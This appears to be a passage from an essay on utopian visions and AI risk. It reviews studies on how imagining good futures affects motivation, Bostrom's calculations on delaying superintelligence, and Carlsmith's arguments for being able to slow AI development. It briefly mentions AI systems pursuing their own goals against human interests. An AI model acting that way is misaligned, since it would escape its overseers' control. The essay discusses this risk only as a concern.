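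If it matters whether the good or the bad comes first, Bostrom's letter uses the better order. It starts with a moment of bliss and then turns to the soot and commuter trains of ordinary life, whereas Carlsmith's earlier talk began with malaria and torture.

Across all three studies, the average effect on willingness to act was 0.66, but this includes the correlations from the first study. The second study's 0.34 is a better estimate of the effect of a few minutes of writing. That estimate is still uncertain, because the two experiments had only about a 56% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30.

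### Green cities and robots

The participants in those studies imagined their own ideal societies, which they presumably liked. In *Greens or Space Invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues gave people a ready-made one. Some participants read about a city with clean energy, plenty of wildlife and just enough wealth that nobody was poor. Others read about a city where robots and computers met almost every need and everyone was rich. A control group described an ordinary day.

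In the first experiment, with 124 people, the three groups did not differ in how much they wanted to change society. But among people who read about the green city, those who liked it more also wanted change more (*d* = 0.89). Liking the high-tech city made no clear difference (*d* = 0.26). Participants rated the high-tech city as less warm and friendly than their own ordinary lives.

The researchers then gave everyone a $1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to four charities. The more people liked the green city, the more likely they were to give to the Sierra Club, an environmental group. There was no such pattern for the high-tech city. Studies in this field rely mostly on stated intentions and rarely measure real behaviour as this one did, though people could donate at most a dollar.

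A second experiment with 288 people found a clearer difference. On a seven-point scale, people who read about the green city rated their likelihood of taking environmental action at 4.05, compared with 3.27 for the high-tech city and 3.35 for the control group. They also believed more strongly that ordinary people could help create their city (5.12 against 4.43, *d* = 0.45), and the researchers think this belief explains part of the green city's effect on how much people try to protect the environment.

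The green city had an advantage because several of the questions were about the environment. When the researchers asked about improving the economy, the groups did not differ. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that a high-tech utopia may motivate things they did not measure, such as support for scientific research.

Carlsmith would probably see the high-tech city as another pile of bananas. But his Utopia resembles it in that both depend on advances most people can't contribute to. If people work mainly for futures they think they can help create, a better description of Utopia won't be enough to motivate them. Carlsmith could answer that people today can help protect the possibility of Utopia, but many may feel powerless to do that too. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked 251 Americans to rate whether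 different groups could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction. On a seven-point scale, governments scored 5.78 and typical citizens 3.04, the lowest of any group.

### Hope against fear

Picturing a good future can also make people less afraid, and fear sometimes moves them to act. Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, tested this on Americans who accepted that human activity contributes to climate change. One group imagined a future that had dealt with the problem, and another imagined a future that had not. Participants in both groups chose three pictures to match the future they imagined and wrote for at least three minutes.

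In the first study, with 413 people, the utopian group expressed stronger intentions to act on climate change than a control group that did no imagining (4.01 versus 3.63 on a seven-point scale). The overall effect was small but statistically significant (coefficient 0.19, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.36). The utopian group also felt more hope, and people who felt more hope had stronger intentions.

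The researchers registered their predictions in advance for the second study, which had 440 people and an extra group who wrote about the Earth's present state. These were the average scores out of seven:

| What people did first | Hope | Fear | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined a good future | 3.74 | 3.39 | 3.62 |
| Imagined a bad future | 2.79 | 4.40 | 3.96 |
| Wrote about the present | 2.85 | 4.22 | 3.93 |
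| Nothing | 3.18 | 3.43 | 3.35 |

This time, imagining a good future had no significant overall effect on intentions (coefficient −0.02, interval −0.23 to 0.20). It raised hope but lowered fear, and fear correlated more strongly with intentions than hope did (0.48 versus 0.18). Daysh and colleagues still think hope can lead to action, and it may, but the drop in fear seems to have reduced motivation about as much as the added hope increased it. People who wrote about the present had intentions nearly as strong as those of people who imagined disaster.

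The result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that utopian thinking makes people more willing to act. Participants in that earlier work were thinking about society in general, whereas climate change already frightens many people, and picturing it solved may relieve them. Work on existential risk is probably closer to the climate case, because fear is already a large part of why people do it.

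### Whose ideal society

Good futures may also be at a disadvantage because they feel further away than bad ones. *(Im)possible Worlds* (Panayiotou, 2020), a doctoral thesis with eleven studies, found this difference and traced it partly to the greater number of dystopias in circulation.

Panayiotou also found that the effect of imagining an ideal world can depend on a person's politics. In one study, imagining one made liberals more critical of the existing system and conservatives more supportive. In two others, shortly before the 2016 American and 2017 British elections, it made people more critical whatever their politics. Two further studies linked idealistic beliefs about social change to support for violence against other groups, but Panayiotou's three follow-up studies found only partial experimental evidence for this link.

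People on both the left and the right engage in utopian thinking. In *Utopianism and Politics*, Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues analysed seven datasets from 2015 to 2023. Utopian thinking was somewhat more common at both political extremes than in the middle in the United States, and more common on the left in Australia. Two people can therefore both become more active after imagining an ideal society, but work against each other.

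### How bad it would be to lose the future

Carlsmith cares more about whether people see how much is at stake in humanity's future than about whether they volunteer or sign petitions. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, came closest to testing whether people see this. They asked people to compare three outcomes adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Almost everyone who thinks extinction is bad will rank these in that order, from best to worst, so the researchers asked those who did whether the difference between the first and second outcomes was worse than the difference between the second and third.

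Most people chose the first step, which kills far more people than the second. Only 23% of a British sample thought the step from 80% to everyone was worse, which would mean that extinction is uniquely bad. In another group, who were told that humanity would have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way" unless it died out, 77% thought so. With the same description, the share rose from 19% to 67% in an American sample and from 37% to 77% among Oxford students. When the researchers only reminded people that humanity could have a long future, the share was 50% in Britain and 39% in America, so the promise of a very good future made a large difference beyond that reminder.

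None of these experiments asked people to imagine a sublime utopia, and that promise came about as close as any of them did. The text is hardly vivid, saying only that war, crime and depression have ended and that people are much happier. Perhaps people can value a good future without picturing it, as long as they believe in it. But the researchers told participants that this future would follow if humanity survived, and Carlsmith can't tell his readers that.

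Without such a promise, people seem to expect much less. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans how good the future would be if humanity survived. The average answer was 4.48 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future also thought extinction would be worse (a correlation of 0.51). The average answer gives some support to Carlsmith's view that people underestimate the future, though his view is about how good it could be, and the participants were asked how good it would be.

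People may change their moral judgments without changing what they want done. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be this century to become society's top priority. One group first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million, which made the stakes of extinction stand out. That group's median answer for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group. Yet when weighing the prevention of extinction against needs such as healthcare and education, that group didn't give it significantly higher priority than the control group did (0.64 against 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3). In another experiment, with 568 people, a short course in weighing the likelihood of a disaster against its size didn't change priorities either. Neither experiment described a good future, so a utopian text might do better.

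Schubert and colleagues also surveyed 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk, who consistently thought extinction was uniquely bad. Of the groups in these studies, this one is the closest to people working on AI risk. But we can't tell from their answers whether hope for a very good future led them to the work, or would help them keep doing it.

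## Whether the hope is dangerous, and what it asks of work on AI risk

Carlsmith takes seriously that people have done terrible things for the sake of paradise. His 2021 essay quotes the novelist Milan Kundera, who thought totalitarian movements won so many followers because they offered an old dream of a world in perfect harmony, united by one will and one faith. Once the dream starts to come true, some people get in the way, and the rulers "build a little gulag on the side of Eden". On this account, the cruelty comes from the dream itself, so better rulers wouldn't have prevented it.

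The philosopher Karl Popper explained in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) how this might happen. Rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint requires a small group with a lot of power. Large changes always upset many people, so the group learns to ignore complaints, including those that would have revealed its mistakes. Popper preferred to tackle the most urgent evils one at a time. Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, added that if a perfect and permanent society were possible, any sacrifice would seem justified to achieve it. He thought no such society was possible, because genuine goods such as liberty and equality conflict.

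Ursula Le Guin criticized past utopias as "aggressive" and "expanding", among other things, though she thought utopias could be different. Her objection is harder for Carlsmith to avoid than Popper's. He has no blueprint, but he pictures a better life as one that goes much further in a direction we already value, and Le Guin might have preferred a utopia with limits on how far it goes.

Critics also say that such hopes distract people from present needs. The science writer Adam Becker makes this charge against Silicon Valley in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks dreams of superintelligent machines and space settlement let billionaires present the growth of their companies as the rescue of humanity while they neglect current problems. This is a good reason to ask who gains from a hopeful vision, but it isn't evidence about whether the vision is possible.

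### Protecting a possibility

Carlsmith replies that people today should protect the possibility of Utopia and leave its design to a wiser civilisation. This addresses most of Popper's worry, since nobody has to force a plan on anyone. It addresses much less of Berlin's, because people can also do harm to protect a future they have no idea how to design.

Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. An official who took this literally could let 100 million people die to lower the risk by one in 100 million. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, recalls that this claim made him "extremely uneasy" in 2016, because politicians might treat it as a guide to policy. Anyone who protects the future therefore needs firm limits on what they will do for its sake. Those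 limits have to come from ordinary morality, because the more valuable the future seems, the more tempting it is to break them.

MacAskill also suggests aiming for what he calls viatopia, an intermediate state from which society can steer itself to a near-best future, rather than for a blueprint. Viatopia requires more than survival, because people must also be able to notice and correct their moral mistakes. That ability matters a great deal if the best futures are as narrow a target as he thinks. The practical part of his series covers space governance, rights for AI systems and how large groups make decisions.

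Viatopia should be easier to agree on than Utopia, because people who disagree about the best life could still agree to keep their options open. But they would still disagree about how society should steer itself. For example, they would have to decide whether digital minds should vote long before anyone reached a near-best future.

### What the hope is for

Carlsmith gives two reasons to think about Utopia even if nobody should design it yet. The first is that the possibility of a profoundly good future is a fact about our situation, and people should know the facts that bear on their decisions. The second is that thinking about Utopia affects what kind of hope people have and what kind of victory they think they are working for.

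The second reason applies to AI safety because so much of the field is about avoiding disaster. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, MacAskill complained that nobody has a picture of a good society in which humans live alongside trillions of AI beings. He admitted that he, a professional moral philosopher, had "no clue" either. Such a picture might help people keep going, though the climate experiments suggest that it could also calm them and weaken their motivation.

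The factual reason seems stronger, but it doesn't affect every decision. A researcher who already thinks human extinction would be a catastrophe won't run different experiments after learning that the future could be a thousand times better than she assumed. She might, however, change her mind about banning advanced AI forever. If the future can't be much better than the present, a permanent ban gives up little and could prevent a disaster. But Carlsmith thinks humanity would need advanced AI, or something equally capable, to get anywhere near its full potential, so believing that the future could be very good makes both extinction and a permanent ban look worse. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he wrote that deciding never to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be "a serious mistake".

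### What a delay costs

A temporary delay is harder to judge. If life could be so much better, every year of delay is a loss, and Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how large that loss might be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. Bostrom assumed that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second and that simulating a human brain takes about 10^17. The supercluster could then support 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 human lives at a time. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay means about 10^29 fewer lives. Counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

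Bostrom concludes from this that safety matters far more than speed, even though the argument seems to favor hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change when a good future begins by years or decades at most. If that future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1% of it, so waiting that long would be worth it if it raised the chance of survival by one percentage point.

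The exact answer depends on how likely survival was to begin with. Let *p* be the chance of survival without the delay, *T* the length of the good future and *d* the length of the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if

(*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*) > *pT*, or *d* < 0.01*T* / (*p* + 0.01).

If *T* is a billion years, the longest worthwhile delay is 10 million years when the delay raises the chance of survival from 99% to 100%, and about 20 million years when it raises the chance from 50% to 51%.

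This formula doesn't include how good life would be. If every year of the future were a hundred times better, both sides of the first inequality would be a hundred times larger, and the answer would stay the same. Carlsmith's claim about the quality of life in Utopia therefore favours neither speed nor caution here. Bostrom's case for caution rests on the length of the future and on the assumption that waiting makes us safer.

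That assumption can't hold for millions of years. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year, which would give humanity about a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years. A long wait is dangerous mainly because something else could destroy us first, and the lost years of Utopia hardly matter by comparison.

### People alive today

A woman who is 80 today gains nothing from a utopia that begins in a thousand years, a problem Bostrom noted in 2003. On a "person-affecting" view, morality is mainly about the welfare of people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, and failing to create new happy people is no loss. Someone with this view should care about speed as well as safety, because people alive today will die of old age unless advanced technology arrives in time.

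More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out what this view implies for AI. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared our goals might cure ageing and disease.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch of superintelligence, they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* can be as high as 97%. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to about 33%.

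The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching. It doesn't mean people should accept such a risk when they could wait for it to fall. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting, the best delay is usually less than ten years, though it depends on the starting risk and how fast safety improves. He thinks safety research will go fastest once there is a finished system to study, so many of his scenarios favour developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

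Here the quality of life after superintelligence matters up to a point. If life would be twice as good, people should accept somewhat more risk to get there sooner. Making it 1,000 or 10,000 times as good adds little to the risk they should accept, because nearly all the value then comes after the launch and people mainly want to maximise their chance of reaching it, which they could miss by dying first or by launching too early. So even on a view that ignores future generations, an enormous upside isn't always a reason to rush.

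Waiting also harms some people more than others. Old and sick people may not live to see a later launch, and people with miserable lives have less to lose from an early one. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off favours moving faster.

Haggstrom finds the exercise reckless. He objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, whom many living people care about, and never asks whether the public consents to the gamble. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. Nobody has asked the dying to consent to a delay either, but most people see a moral difference between failing to save someone and risking everyone's life.

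Haggstrom also suspects that Bostrom can always fall back on saying that he only explored one point of view. Bostrom did say something like this in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible one. In a note at the top of the paper, he says he had planned to analyse the timing with future generations included, but set this aside for later work that "might never get done". This is a large omission for anyone who wants to base policy on the paper, since *Astronomical Waste* suggests that including future generations could change the answer completely.

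### Hope from an AI company

Haggstrom is especially worried about one possible reader, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagined AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center" that could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. He argued that people need hope as well as fear to motivate them. He also admitted that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits of AI.

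Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is about the dangers of AI, including systems that pursue their own goals, misuse, concentrated power and lost jobs. Haggstrom commends him for writing openly about them, but thinks he treats more capable AI as the only way forward. The essay closes with faith that humanity will find the strength to prevail, and the line "We have no time to lose." Haggstrom thinks this sounds like a man who sees himself as a superhero, and suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does.

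Amodei's optimism is weaker evidence than the same optimism from someone with nothing to gain, because his company can profit from it. His interests don't show that he is wrong, since a profitable vision can also be true. His optimism would be more convincing if it sometimes led the company to do things that cost it money, such as slowing down.

### Carlsmith goes to Anthropic

Carlsmith now works for Amodei's company, Anthropic, after several years of writing about AI and power. In 2024 he finished a series of essays called *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. According to his website, the essays are about how agents with different values should treat one another and when it is right to seek or share power. In July 2025 he gave a public talk called "Can goodness compete?" His website still displays a line from the Utopia essay, "There are oceans we have barely dipped a toe into", and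 its logo refers to the "true city", a name for Utopia that he once heard.

His interest in power bears on Kundera's worry. Many people fear AI because a very powerful system whose values were slightly wrong might create a future with almost nothing good in it. Carlsmith thinks this argument also applies "quite directly" to differences between human values. If he is right, we shouldn't trust anyone who has complete power to realise a beautiful vision of Utopia, even if they are sincere.

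In November 2025 Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help write Claude's constitution, the document that describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have. In a post about the decision, he considers the objection that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey such documents, so better wording won't help much. He has some sympathy with this, but he thinks an obedient system could also cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what it was asked, as in the story of King Midas, and that the document may affect other risks, such as people using AI to seize power. He also thought he was unusually well suited to the work and wanted to see up close what he had been writing about.

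Carlsmith thinks the technology that Anthropic and its competitors are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but is less sure of this than he would like. He thinks the best available plan for superintelligence is to get lucky or have weaker AI systems solve the safety problem, and he calls this "nowhere near good enough".

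Carlsmith also has a financial interest. In the discussion below the post, he said he would accept shares in Anthropic for now, partly to donate money and partly for his own and his family's security. He acknowledged the conflict of interest and said he might give up the shares later. The shares could bias what he writes about AI companies, although his main conclusions since the move are hardly convenient for his employer.

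### Slowing down

In a 2026 essay responding to Bostrom, Carlsmith, speaking for himself, argues for being able to slow AI development when safety requires it. He calls it "a morally glaring omission" to ignore future people when the whole future is at risk, but he also thinks a delay of a few years could be worthwhile for people alive today.

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. If superintelligence would end all those deaths, a year's delay is worth it for people alive now if it cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least roughly 0.75 percentage points. For humanity as a whole, the reduction only has to exceed the 0.1% annual risk from other dangers. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve such reductions for at least a few years.

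Bostrom puts the annual risk of death at 2.5%, because people have about 40 years left on average. Carlsmith's figure is better for a short delay, because the world's population is fairly young and most people alive today won't die in the next few years. Over several decades, the death rate among them would rise, making Bostrom's figure more realistic.

Carlsmith also criticises some supporters of a slowdown for sometimes talking as if a 1% risk of catastrophe would justify waiting, or as if nobody should proceed without something close to proof of safety. He thinks they forget that waiting is dangerous too, and that the case for waiting depends on how much safer each further year makes us.

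Countries might still refuse to wait because they expect their rivals to go ahead. Carlsmith doesn't think this has to happen. In one of his examples, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so you do better to hold back as well. Because each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, expecting a rival to rush can help cause a race.

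Some people in the industry now want to slow down. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies agree on safety standards. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has gone further and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Even under this plan, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who introduce a podcast interview about it.

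A delay that long would be hard to enforce. Governments can watch the large data centres that train AI, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power developers need. By one estimate Carlsmith cites, the amount needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if a leading developer paused, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years. Carlsmith thinks an international agreement could work for a few years, but doubts it could last for decades.

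Governments could try to find every secret project, but Carlsmith says the surveillance this would take "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself". His greatest concern about slowing AI is that it could concentrate power, especially if one country or alliance used military dominance to impose the rules on everyone else. He also worries that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states. He still wants serious work on ways to slow down, but he would oppose a particular plan if these dangers outweighed the safety it offered, even if some risk from AI remained.
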